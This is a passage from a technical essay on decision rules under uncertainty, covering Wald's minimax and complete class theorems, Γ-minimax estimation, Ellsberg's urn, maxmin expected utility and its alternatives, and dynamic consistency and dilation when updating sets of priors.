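Wald treated such problems as games of the kind the mathematician John von Neumann had studied. Nature picks the environment, the agent picks a rule without seeing Nature's choice, and the agent loses an amount equal to the risk. Wald admitted that we can hardly say that Nature wants the agent to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as though it did.

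The minimax theorem compares two versions of the game. In one, the agent learns Nature's prior before choosing a rule. In the other, the agent has to choose first. Knowing the prior can't hurt, so the agent does at least as well in the first version. According to the theorem, it does no better:

max over priors of (min over rules of average risk) = min over rules of (max over M of risk).

(Strictly, the maxima and minima may be limits that no single prior or rule reaches.)

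Wald's proof requires bounded losses, an agent who is free to use lotteries, and a compact set of possible final decisions. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. The proof also requires technical conditions on the observations and their cost. If M is compact as well, and losses vary continuously across it, then a least favourable prior exists and every minimax rule has the lowest possible average risk under that prior. The coin problem meets all these conditions.

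In the farmer's choice among three crops, every prior that puts a weight below 1/3 on the first rainfall model is least favourable and leads to crop B, the worst-case choice.

When M isn't compact, the worst-case choice may not match any prior. Suppose an agent estimates a length, which could be any real number, from n measurements with normally distributed errors of known variance σ². The mean of the measurements has a constant risk of σ²/n, and Hoff shows that it is minimax. Yet no prior makes it the best estimate on average. Estimates based on normal priors approach it as the priors widen, but never reach it. If σ² is also unknown and has no upper limit, every estimator's highest risk is infinite, so the worst-case rule can't rank them, much as with AIXI's candidate set.

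### The complete class theorem

Wald calls a Pareto optimal rule *admissible*. Any other rule is dominated, meaning that the risk of some other rule is never higher and sometimes lower. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) began a series of results that led to the complete class theorem. Under this theorem, if M is compact and the other conditions hold, any rule that isn't the best on average under any prior is dominated by a rule that is the best on average under some prior.

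The proof applies the minimax theorem to an altered problem. For any rule R with bounded risk, subtracting R's risk in each environment from the losses there gives R a risk of 0 everywhere. A minimax rule for the altered problem has a risk of at most 0 in every environment, so in the original problem it is never worse than R. By the minimax theorem, it is also best on average under some prior. This still holds in the original problem, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the agent does. If R isn't best under that prior, the two rules have different risks in some environment, so the minimax rule dominates R.

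The theorem can reveal faults in rules that look sensible. Suppose the agent knows that the length lies between two limits. It might estimate the length as the mean of its measurements, or as the nearer limit if the mean falls outside them. Wald showed that no prior leads to this estimate, so another rule must dominate it.

However, the prior that the theorem supplies may be absurd. For the coin, nothing dominates X/n. It is best under a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails, because X/n is then exactly right every time. But this prior gives no probability to mixed results, so the agent can answer anything after a mixed result. It could answer 1 after a mixed result with mostly tails and 0 after any other mixed result, and its rule would still be best under this prior, although X/n dominates it. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality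 with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that best rules under a prior can be inadmissible, and that a prior spread over the whole of M prevents this if the risks are sufficiently continuous.

Savage's theorem derives a prior from one person's preferences over all acts, whereas Wald's theorem attaches a prior to each admissible rule separately, and that prior need not represent anyone's beliefs.

### When a lottery helps

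Lotteries don't help with the coin. Suppose an agent states 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Stating 0.5 instead lowers its expected loss by 0.01, whatever p is. Hodges and Lehmann showed that the agent can ignore lotteries for any convex loss, meaning one where the loss from the average guess is never more than the average loss from the guesses.

Lotteries help when the agent must choose among separate options that it can't blend. For the farmer, the lottery between crops A and C reduced the largest regret from 6 to about 4.4. No prior makes the farmer's lowest achievable average regret higher than this. The prior that reaches this limit puts weight 5/11 on the first model and gives A and C equal average regret. A farmer who minimizes average regret under that prior would therefore accept the lottery but gain nothing from it.

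The lottery limits the farmer's expected regret before the draw. If the draw selects A and the second model is true, the regret is still 8.

### A prior that depends on the number of tosses

It is hard to defend the least favourable prior as a belief about the coin. Three agents with the same coin and the same lack of information may plan different numbers of tosses:

| Planned tosses | Least favourable prior | Prior probability that p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
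|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1), which is uniform | 20% |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 47% |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 96% |

The number of tosses an agent plans to make is not evidence about the coin's bias, but planning more tosses can change the prior from a uniform one to one that puts nearly all its probability close to fair. An agent that made 100 tosses and then decided to make 9,900 more would need to replace its original prior, Beta(5, 5), because updating that prior on all 10,000 tosses doesn't give the minimax estimate for 10,000 tosses.

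The implied prior also depends on the loss function. Suppose the loss is (d − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so that errors count for more when the coin is heavily biased. The risk of X/n is then 1/n for every coin. Hoff shows that, for any number of tosses, X/n is minimax under this loss and the uniform prior is least favourable. After 10 heads in 100 tosses, the agent should therefore estimate 0.10 instead of 0.14, even though it has learned nothing new about the coin.

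A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the prior was never meant as a belief. Wald recommended minimax rules for cases where a prior doesn't exist or the agent doesn't know it, and used priors mainly as a mathematical tool. Whatever anyone believes about p, the minimax estimate's expected squared error after 100 tosses is at most 1/484, as long as the tosses are independent and p stays fixed.

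The same limit holds for a much larger candidate set. In another example that Wald credits to Hodges and Lehmann, the agent estimates the mean of an unknown distribution from independent measurements. The distribution can be any one whose values lie between 0 and 1. If X is the sum of the measurements, the coin formula is still minimax and its highest risk is the same. For a given mean, a quantity that is always 0 or 1 has the largest variance, so no other distribution gives the formula a higher risk than a coin with that mean. An averaging agent would need a prior over all these distributions.

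This is a good reason to want a guarantee, but not a decisive reason to prefer this estimate. X/n also has a guarantee that requires no belief about p, since its risk after 100 tosses is at most 1/400. The minimax estimate lowers that limit by 17% but more than doubles the risk if p is 0.1, so it would be a poor choice for estimating the frequency of a rare disease.

### Restricting the set of priors

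Γ-minimax lets the agent use partial knowledge about p without settling on one prior. The agent accepts a set of priors, Γ, and chooses the rule whose highest average risk over Γ is lowest. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places this between the two older approaches, because the agent minimizes average risk under a single prior if Γ contains only that prior, and follows the minimax rule if Γ contains every prior. In *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020), Γ may consist of all priors that satisfy certain bounds on their moments, or on the probability they give some interval.

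Suppose the coin comes from a mint whose coins have an average p of 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. Let Γ be the set of all priors that fit these facts. Beta(49.5, 49.5) is a least favourable member of Γ, and the Γ-minimax estimate after 100 tosses is (X + 49.5)/199. After 60 heads, this estimate is 0.55, whereas the minimax estimate is 0.59 and X/n is 0.60. Its average risk is at most 0.00124 under every prior in Γ, well below the minimax estimate's risk of 1/484. The same prior remains least favourable for any number of tosses up to 9,801, so within that range it depends on what the agent knows about the mint, not on the sample size.

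Partial knowledge of a prior can be almost as useful as the complete prior. Joshi (1975), in *On the Minimax Estimation of a Random Probability with Known First N Moments*, studied an agent that will see N tosses and knows the first N moments of the distribution from which p is drawn. The best estimate depends on only one moment beyond those N. Joshi proved that as N grows, the ratio of this agent's minimax risk to the lowest possible average risk for an agent that knows the whole distribution approaches 1.

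The Γ-minimax guarantee limits risk only on average over the mint's coins. If the agent gets a coin with p = 0.9, the risk of its estimate is about 0.04, roughly 19 times the minimax limit.

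## Ellsberg's urn: choosing by the worst expected utility

Many people bet as if they used Γ-minimax, a method from statistics, when they know only some of the odds. The best-known example is in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Many thoughtful people who consider it make choices that violate one of Savage's axioms, and don't want to change their choices after they notice.

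### The bets

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in a proportion the bettor isn't told. Before drawing one ball at random, the bettor makes two choices. The first is between a bet on red and a bet on black, and the second is between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". A winning bet pays $100 and a losing bet pays nothing.

Let b be the probability of drawing black, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3, and let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0.

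| Bet | Pays on red | Pays on black | Pays on yellow | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires b to be below 1/3, while the second requires 1 − b to be below 2/3, which puts b above 1/3. The bettor's attitude to risk can't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible prizes.

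These choices break Savage's axiom P2, his formal version of the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid $100 on yellow, they would become the second pair of bets. P2 says that this change shouldn't affect the choice, since the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow. But the change does affect what the bettor knows about the chance of winning. Adding yellow to black produces a known chance of 2/3, while adding yellow to red turns a known chance of 1/3 into an unknown one.

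Of the four rules, only the worst-case rule gives the common answers. The worst expected utilities are 1/3 and 0 in the first pair of bets, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the second. Averaging can't give both answers under any prior. Unanimity doesn't rank the bets in either pair, because b may be above or below 1/3. Under the regret rule, the bets in each pair tie, because each has a largest regret of 1/3.

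The rule takes the worst case over the candidate probabilities, not over the ball drawn. Every bet loses on some colour, so a rule based only on the lowest possible prize would treat all four bets as equal.

### How often people choose this way

Ellsberg gathered his answers informally and gives no percentages. He reports that most people avoided the unknown odds, a minority sought them, and some, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Several people who violated the axioms, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, stood by their choices after reconsidering them.

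The preference does more than break ties. In another version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people bet on red from the known urn even when it held only 49 red balls. Letting them first draw one red and one black ball from the unknown urn made little difference.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) reports that 80% of subjects avoided ambiguity in a later experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy. Halevy also tested whether subjects could reduce compound lotteries, which means multiplying out the odds when one lottery decides which other lottery they will play. Of the 84% who couldn't, 95% avoided ambiguity, while 96% of those who could were indifferent to it.

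Ambiguity aversion isn't universal. Hill notes that when the balls may have ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn. Some experiments also find that most people seek ambiguity when the bets involve losses.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Savage showed which preferences amount to maximising expected utility. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did the same for the worst-case rule in a paper they published in 1989. An earlier version is Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. An act in their theorem assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. The main axioms are:

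- Weak order: the preferences form an ordering, as in Savage's P1.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- Certainty independence: for any constant act h and any α between 0 and 1, f is better than g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is better than αg + (1 − α)h.
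- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The theorem says that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a credal set C such that the person ranks every act f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

If the person isn't indifferent among all acts, C is unique.

The usual independence axiom, which gives expected utility, lets h be any act. The urn shows why this is too strong for someone who avoids ambiguity. Suppose a bettor finds bets on black and yellow equally good, and can also toss a fair coin to choose between them. Under the usual axiom, the coin toss must be exactly as good as betting on black. But the coin toss wins with probability b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2 = 1/3, whatever b is, while a bet on black might have no chance of winning. Uncertainty aversion allows the bettor to prefer the coin toss.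 Certainty independence still seems reasonable, because a constant act gives the same lottery in every state and so can't provide this hedge.

The proof represents each act by its list of utilities, one per state, and lets I(a) be the utility of the constant act that is exactly as good as the act with list a. Certainty independence implies that adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to I(a), and that doubling every entry doubles I(a). Uncertainty aversion then gives

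I(a + a′) ≥ I(a) + I(a′).

A function with these properties is the lowest of some family of weighted averages. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and the weights add up to 1, so each average is an expectation under some probability distribution. C is the set of these distributions.

Certainty independence also implies, less obviously, that caution can't depend on the stakes. Shrinking the utilities of two bets by the same factor is the same as mixing both with a constant act worth 0, so the person must rank the smaller bets the same way. The cautious bettor whom Ellsberg imagines violates this condition by following a best guess when playing for pennies and considering the worst case only when the stakes are important.

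### Where the set comes from

The theorem lets us derive C from a person's choices, but not the reason the person has that set. A bettor who treats b as lying between 0.2 and 0.5 satisfies the axioms, and so does one who uses the whole range from 0 to 2/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that C may be either the set of priors that someone with too little information regards as possible or the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem like Wald's.

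The difference matters because a small set can reflect good information or a high tolerance for ambiguity. Hill explains that, if two people have the same utility function, the first is more averse to uncertainty than the second exactly when the first person's set contains the second's. If a bettor behaves as though b were between 0.2 and 0.5, we can't tell from their choices alone whether they have evidence for those limits or mind ambiguity less. This is awkward for public decisions in which scientists are supposed to supply the facts and other people the values.

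Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, avoid the problem by making the information part of what the agent ranks. The agent is told that the true distribution lies in a set P, and compares pairs (P, f), so it can compare the same act under different information. The axioms lead to the value

min over p in φ(P) of E_p[u(f)],

where φ(P) is the set that the agent selects after hearing P. An agent that selects all of P is as cautious as possible, and one that selects a single distribution maximises expected utility. P describes the information and φ describes the attitude to it, so either can change while the other stays fixed.

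With extra axioms, the agent selects its set by shrinking P towards its centre, and the value of an act becomes

ε × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre).

The centre is the Steiner point, a kind of average position for a convex set. In Ellsberg's urn it is b = 1/3. With ε = 3/4, the agent acts as though b were between 1/12 and 7/12, which makes the bet on black worth 1/12 and "red or yellow" worth 5/12. Ellsberg had already proposed a rule of this form, building on work by Hodges and Lehmann. His rule uses a best estimate instead of the centre and weights it according to how much the person trusts it.

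This approach suits an agent whose M comes from known facts, such as the number of red balls, but is less useful when nobody can supply P.

### Three objections to the worst-case rule

One remote possibility can determine the rule's choice. In an example that Hill discusses, an urn contains black and white balls in a completely unknown ratio. If C allows every probability of black from 0 to 1, a bet on black is worth 0. The rule therefore ranks this bet below a bet on black from a second urn in which exactly 1 ball in 100 is black, only because the first urn might contain no black balls.

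Hill answers that C doesn't have to contain every distribution the information allows. An agent that considers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 values the bet at 0.4 and chooses the unknown urn. This deals with the example, but the agent needs a reason for setting the lower bound at 0.4, and neither the rule nor the theorem provides one.

The lower limit matters so much because the rule depends only on the edges of the set. Suppose a bettor considers values of b from 0.3 to 0.6. Black is the better bet over almost nine-tenths of this range, but the rule picks red because 0.3 is below 1/3. If the lower limit were 0.34, the rule would pick black. Using statistical methods to choose the set doesn't remove this sensitivity. After 60 successes in 100 trials, Simeone's confidence region puts the probability of success above about 0.45 if the tolerated error is 5%, and above about 0.48 if it is 20%.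 With the same data, an agent offered a known 46% chance of the same prize would take it if the tolerated error is 5% and refuse it if it is 20%.

An agent following the rule can also turn down very good gambles. Suppose a bet wins $10 or loses $1, with a probability of winning between 0.05 and 0.9. Its expected value is positive whenever that probability is above 1/11, or about 0.09. At 0.05 the expected value is −$0.45, so a worst-case agent that values every dollar equally refuses. Under the rule of Gajdos and colleagues with ε = 3/4, the lowest probability the agent considers is about 0.16, so the worst-case expected value is about $0.72 and the agent accepts.

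Ellsberg expected this kind of caution to favour familiar courses of action over new ones, whose odds are harder to judge. He thought some people would like this about his rule and others wouldn't. He also warned that confidence in the familiar option may come from overlooking its dangers.

He imagines a follower of Savage complaining that the cautious bettor counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. The bettor replies that when the estimate rests on little evidence, the rule leads to actions whose expected utility doesn't depend much on which distribution is right, without giving up too much expected utility under the estimate. This is a reasonable defence of a rule that mixes the estimate with the worst case, but not of the pure worst-case rule, which puts no limit on how much the agent gives up.

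### Softer rules

The simplest alternative, α-maxmin, gives some weight to the best case:

α × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over C).

With α = 1 this is the worst-case rule. In Ellsberg's urn, values of α above 1/2 produce the common choices, and values below 1/2 produce the minority's preference for unknown odds. The rule can also explain why people prefer the unknown urn when there are ten colours. If C contains every possible composition, a bet on one colour from the unknown urn is worth 1 − α. With α = 0.7, that is 0.3, which is worse than a known chance of 1/2 but better than a known chance of 1/10. However, the rule ignores all expected utilities between the worst and the best.

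The smooth model of the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji uses every distribution. The agent puts weights μ(p) on the candidate distributions and ranks acts by

Σ μ(p) φ(E_p[u(f)]).

(This φ is a function of a number, unlike the φ that selects a set.) If φ is a straight line, this is the averaging rule. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. A curved φ also answers Woodbury's argument that second-order probabilities always average out into a single probability, because the agent applies φ before averaging.

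A remote possibility now counts only in proportion to its weight. Suppose φ is the square root, and the agent gives a weight of 1% to an urn with no black balls and 99% to one where b = 1/2. Betting on black is as good as a known 0.49 chance of winning, so the agent prefers it to red, whereas the worst-case rule would choose red.

However, the agent again needs weights, which the worst-case rule was meant to avoid. The model separates belief (μ) from attitude (φ), but Gajdos and colleagues point out that it separates attitude from the available information only if the beliefs revealed by the agent's choices match that information.

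Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought methods from robust control engineering into macroeconomics, start from a single reference model q that the agent only partly trusts. Their multiplier preferences rank acts by

min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)) }.

The sum is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, which is 0 if p equals q and grows as p moves away from it. The agent considers the worst distribution, but a distribution far from q has to be much worse to make up for the penalty. A large θ means that the agent trusts q, and a small θ brings it closer to assuming the worst possible outcome. This removes the sharp edge of the set, because distributions lose influence gradually. (The worst-case rule corresponds to a penalty of 0 inside C and an infinite penalty outside it.)

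Applied directly to the colour of the ball, though, multiplier preferences don't produce Ellsberg's pattern. If q gives each colour a probability of 1/3, the bets on red and black have the same distribution of prizes under q, and the formula gives them the same value. It treats the known proportion of red balls as no more reliable than the guess about black ones. To avoid this, the agent can apply the penalty only to its weights on the possible compositions of the urn. The minimum then works out as

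−θ ln Σ μ(p) exp(−E_p[u(f)]/θ),

which ranks acts in the same way as a smooth model with φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ).

The table compares the rules on Ellsberg's four bets. Each entry is the known chance of winning that the agent finds as good as the bet. In the last two rows, the agent gives equal weight to an urn with no black balls and an urn with no yellow balls.

| Rule | Red | Black | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
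|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Worst case and centre, ε = 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Smooth, φ(x) = √x | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Multiplier on compositions, θ = 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

All five rules lead to the common choices, so those choices don't show which rule people follow or whether people consider only the worst case.

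### Are these preferences a mistake?

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who was himself inclined to make Ellsberg's choices, thought that people should correct them. His argument combines the two pairs of bets. In option A, the bettor tosses a fair coin and gets the bet on red if it lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. In option B, heads gives the bet on black and tails gives the bet on "red or yellow". Someone with the common preferences prefers A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so it seems they should prefer A. But whatever colour the ball is, both options win with probability 1/2.

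A defender can reply that the bets in option B hedge each other. Black is a poor bet if there are few black balls, and "red or yellow" is a poor bet if there are many, so choosing between them by a coin toss removes the ambiguity that each has alone. A bettor who applies the worst-case rule to each option as a whole is indifferent between A and B. Raiffa's argument assumes that a preference that holds after heads and after tails must also hold before the toss. This is the sure-thing principle again, so the argument shows a drawback of giving up the principle but may not persuade someone who already rejects it.

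*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), the published version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper, argues that accepting these choices as rational means accepting others that most economists would call absurd. They borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, which counts a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains it to them. Ellsberg's bettors pass this test when they think about the urn alone, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the bettors would fail it if they saw what their preferences imply for decisions made in several steps.

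For an example involving sunk costs, suppose the prize is worth 10 and the bettor can first pay a fee to make yellow win as well. The bettor then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses between red and black. If the fee is 3, the best worst-case plan is to pay and choose black, which is worth 20/3 − 3, or about 3.7. If the fee is 4, the best plan is not to pay and to choose red, which is worth about 3.3. A bettor who carries out these plans chooses black after paying and red after not paying, although the prizes and information at the final choice are the same in both cases.

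The fee affects the choice indirectly, by deciding whether the bettor would have won on yellow. Winning on yellow is what made black the safer part of the plan. But when the bettor chooses, the ball can no longer be yellow, so the example is still a problem for anyone who thinks that only outcomes that remain possible should count.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these seemingly unreasonable results come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Hill argues that even if the objections are right, one has to weigh them against the advantage of letting the quality of the evidence affect a decision. Gilboa and colleagues, who objected to an arbitrary prior in the vaccine case, describe rationality as a compromise between coherence and justification, so on their view consistency over time doesn't by itself determine what is rational.

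Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that subjects avoid unknown odds out of habit. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than the person they approach, or can influence the result, so it makes sense to be suspicious of unknown odds. Subjects remain suspicious in the laboratory, where nobody can change the urn. If this explanation is right, theorists shouldn't build the habit into a theory of rational choice, any more than they should revise arithmetic because people get sums wrong.

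Halevy's results fit this explanation well, since nearly all the subjects who could multiply out the odds were indifferent to ambiguity. They also fit the idea that people differ in how they treat layers of uncertainty, which the curve in the smooth model describes. A mistake about probabilities can hardly explain why Savage stood by his choices. The preference may be a misplaced habit for most people and a considered view for a few.

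Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't object to caution when another party knows the composition of the urn or can change it. An agent that suspects this should treat the bet as a game against that party. They cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's advice that investors who can't assess the odds should ask whether the other side knows any more than they do.

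## Ellsberg's urn in two stages: learning with a set of priors

Ellsberg's bettors choose once and then see the ball. In most decisions some information arrives along the way, and an agent with a set of priors has to decide how to update the set. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Combined with the worst-case rule, this can make an agent abandon its plan after learning something it knew it might learn, and even pay to avoid learning it.

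### The announcement

The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the bettor wins $100. Otherwise, the bettor must name red or black, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. The bettor knows these rules from the start.

Planning to name black is the same as betting on "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Planning to name red is the same as betting on "red or yellow", which wins with probability 1 − b, where b is again the probability of black. Since b may be anything from 0 to 2/3, this chance may be as low as 1/3, so a worst-case bettor plans to name black.

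Now suppose the ball isn't yellow. For each prior, Bayes' rule gives

P(black | not yellow) = b / (1/3 + b)

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b).

As b rises from 0 to 2/3, the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3 and that of red falls from 1 to 1/3. The bettor names red because its probability is at least 1/3, while black's could be 0.

| When the bettor compares the plans | Lowest chance if naming black | Lowest chance if naming red |
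|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "yellow" | 1 | 1 |
| After "not yellow" | 0 | 1/3 |

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) analyses this urn with the full range for b. The reversal doesn't depend on the extreme values. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) uses a range for b of 1/6 to 1/2. After the bettor learns "not yellow", the lowest chances are 1/3 for black and 2/5 for red, and the bettor still switches.

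A bettor with a single prior would not switch. If b is above 1/3, black is the better colour to name both before and after the announcement, and if b is below 1/3, red is. The bettor with a set of priors switches because the announcement changes which prior is worst. Before the announcement, a shortage of black balls doesn't hurt the plan to name black, because it means there are more yellow ones. After "not yellow" is announced, the yellow balls can no longer make up for the shortage.

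An agent is dynamically consistent if, after each observation, it still wants to carry out the plan it chose at the start. In Epstein and Schneider's version of this condition, if two plans are the same up to now and one will be at least as good as the other after every possible observation, it must also be at least as good today. In the urn, naming red is better after "not yellow" and equally good after "yellow", yet the bettor initially prefers the other plan.

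The problem extends beyond the worst-case rule. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, compare this game with one in which yellow pays nothing. People commonly prefer to name black if yellow pays and red if it doesn't. But once the bettor knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two games offer the same choice. A bettor who considers only what can still happen must therefore name the same colour in both, and so can't follow both of the common preferences.

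Hill (2020) thinks the conflict arises because the standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency incorrectly. Most economists accept the usual formulation and look for something to give up.

### What a reversal can cost

Suppose the bettor starts with a ticket that pays $100 on red or yellow. This ticket is worth $33 in the worst case and a ticket on black or yellow is worth $67, so the bettor pays $10 to swap the first for the second. If the bettor then learns that the ball isn't yellow, they pay another $10 to swap back. If it is yellow, both tickets win and the first $10 was wasted. Either way, the bettor would have done better to keep the original ticket.

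Siniscalchi has an example in which the damage is larger. An agent must guess whether the state of the world is A or B, and first sees a signal. Under one prior, the state and the signal are both A with probability 90%. Under another, they are both B with probability 90%. The remaining 10% is the same in both, 5% for each of the two ways the signal can be wrong. The agent's set contains these two priors and all their mixtures. (Siniscalchi leaves the error rate open, and 5% is one possible value.)

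The signal is right 90% of the time under every prior, so the agent plans to follow it. Then the signal turns out to be A. Under the second prior, a signal of A is always an error, so guessing A might have no chance of being right. Guessing B is right with probability at least 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, so the agent guesses B. By the same reasoning it guesses A after a signal of B. It ends up betting against a good signal and wins 10% of the time under every prior, when it could have won 90% of the time. (If it may toss a coin, it will do that instead and win half the time.)

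A very wide set of priors can also stop an agent from learning. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, note that if the set contains every prior, and the data are possible in every state, then updating each prior leaves the set unchanged. In the example of the coin whose bias an agent estimated from 100 tosses, a prior that is certain of one bias stays certain of it whatever happens. After 60 heads, an agent that updates every prior and then guards against the worst squared error will estimate 0.5, the same as after 10 heads or 90. Wald's minimax agent avoids this by choosing its whole estimation rule before the first toss.

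### Dilation

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior never loses, on average, by looking at free evidence before it acts. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick one action for all possible observations, so the most it can expect is the highest average value of any single action. With the evidence, it can pick the best action for each observation, and the average of those best values is at least as high.

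This fails for the worst-case rule. In the two-stage urn, a bettor who expects to switch to red after hearing "not yellow" would pay up to $33 to commit to a colour before the announcement. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give a case in which every possible observation makes the agent's beliefs vaguer. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent may bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't.

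If X holds k black marbles, Y holds 10 − k, so

P(black) = ½ × k/10 + ½ × (10 − k)/10 = ½,

whatever k is. The bet has an expected gain of exactly 1. Now suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin selected. If the answer is X, the probability of black is k/10, which may be anything from 0 to 1. If the answer is Y, it is (10 − k)/10, which has the same range. Both answers replace a precise probability with complete ignorance. This is dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman studied in a 1993 paper.

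After either answer, the bet's expected gain ranges from −1 to 3, so a worst-case agent refuses it and gets 0. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 1 not to hear the answer.

The urn's name is relevant to the marble's colour, but the agent can't tell in which direction, so the wider range isn't obviously an error about the marbles. The mistake seems to be acting on it. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent whose uncertainty is a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that this avoids dilation. Here, ignoring the urn's name would let the agent take the bet whichever urn the coin selected. But an agent that ignores evidence only when this suits its earlier plan is really committing itself to that plan.

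Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule, and use maximality, the test Walley favours. After learning the urn, the agent may bet or not bet, and it can't predict which it will do. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. That is an improvement, but an agent using the rule may still make such payments, which they begin by calling irrational.

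### Filling out the set

Epstein and Schneider keep the worst-case rule and prior-by-prior updating, and restrict the set of priors instead. They prove that, given some milder conditions, an agent that follows the worst-case rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. In a rectangular set, combining one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' updated probabilities after it always gives a member of the set.

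The set for the two-stage urn isn't rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + b, which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of red after "not yellow" also ranges from 1/3 to 1. But the first is highest when b is 2/3 and the second when b is 0, so no prior in the original set has both at their highest. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one must allow this combination, and then

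highest P(red) = 1 × 1 = 1

highest P(black) = 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

The bet on "black or yellow" loses on red, so its lowest chance is now 0. The bet on "red or yellow" loses on black, so its lowest chance is still 1/3. The bettor therefore plans from the start to name red, and carries out the plan. The drawback of this consistency is that the bettor values a known 2/3 chance at nothing, as if all 90 balls might be red, even though everyone knows that only 30 are.

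The distortion is milder with Epstein and Schneider's narrower range, but it still reverses the ranking, because "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 4/9 while "red or yellow" stays at 1/2. They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this urn. They also distinguish the distributions that an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences, which also reflects reasoning backwards from later choices. This distinction makes the enlarged set less absurd as a description of the bettor's choices, but a bettor who wants the 2/3 chance still has to give it up.

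Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", the original set would already be rectangular. The probability of red is 1/3 under every prior, and after "not red" black may have any probability from 0 to 1, so the set contains every combination of these probabilities.

Epstein and Schneider think rectangular sets are natural when an agent's uncertainty concerns one step at a time. Their example is a quantity that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where the agent knows only that the probability of moving up lies in some interval, say 0.4 to 0.6, and may differ from step to step. The same kind of independence between stages makes planning feasible in robust Markov decision processes. But a rectangular set is too cautious for a coin with one fixed bias in that interval. Two tosses of such a coin differ with probability at least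 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. In the rectangular set, that probability can be as low as 0.4, because the probability of heads on the second toss may be 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails.

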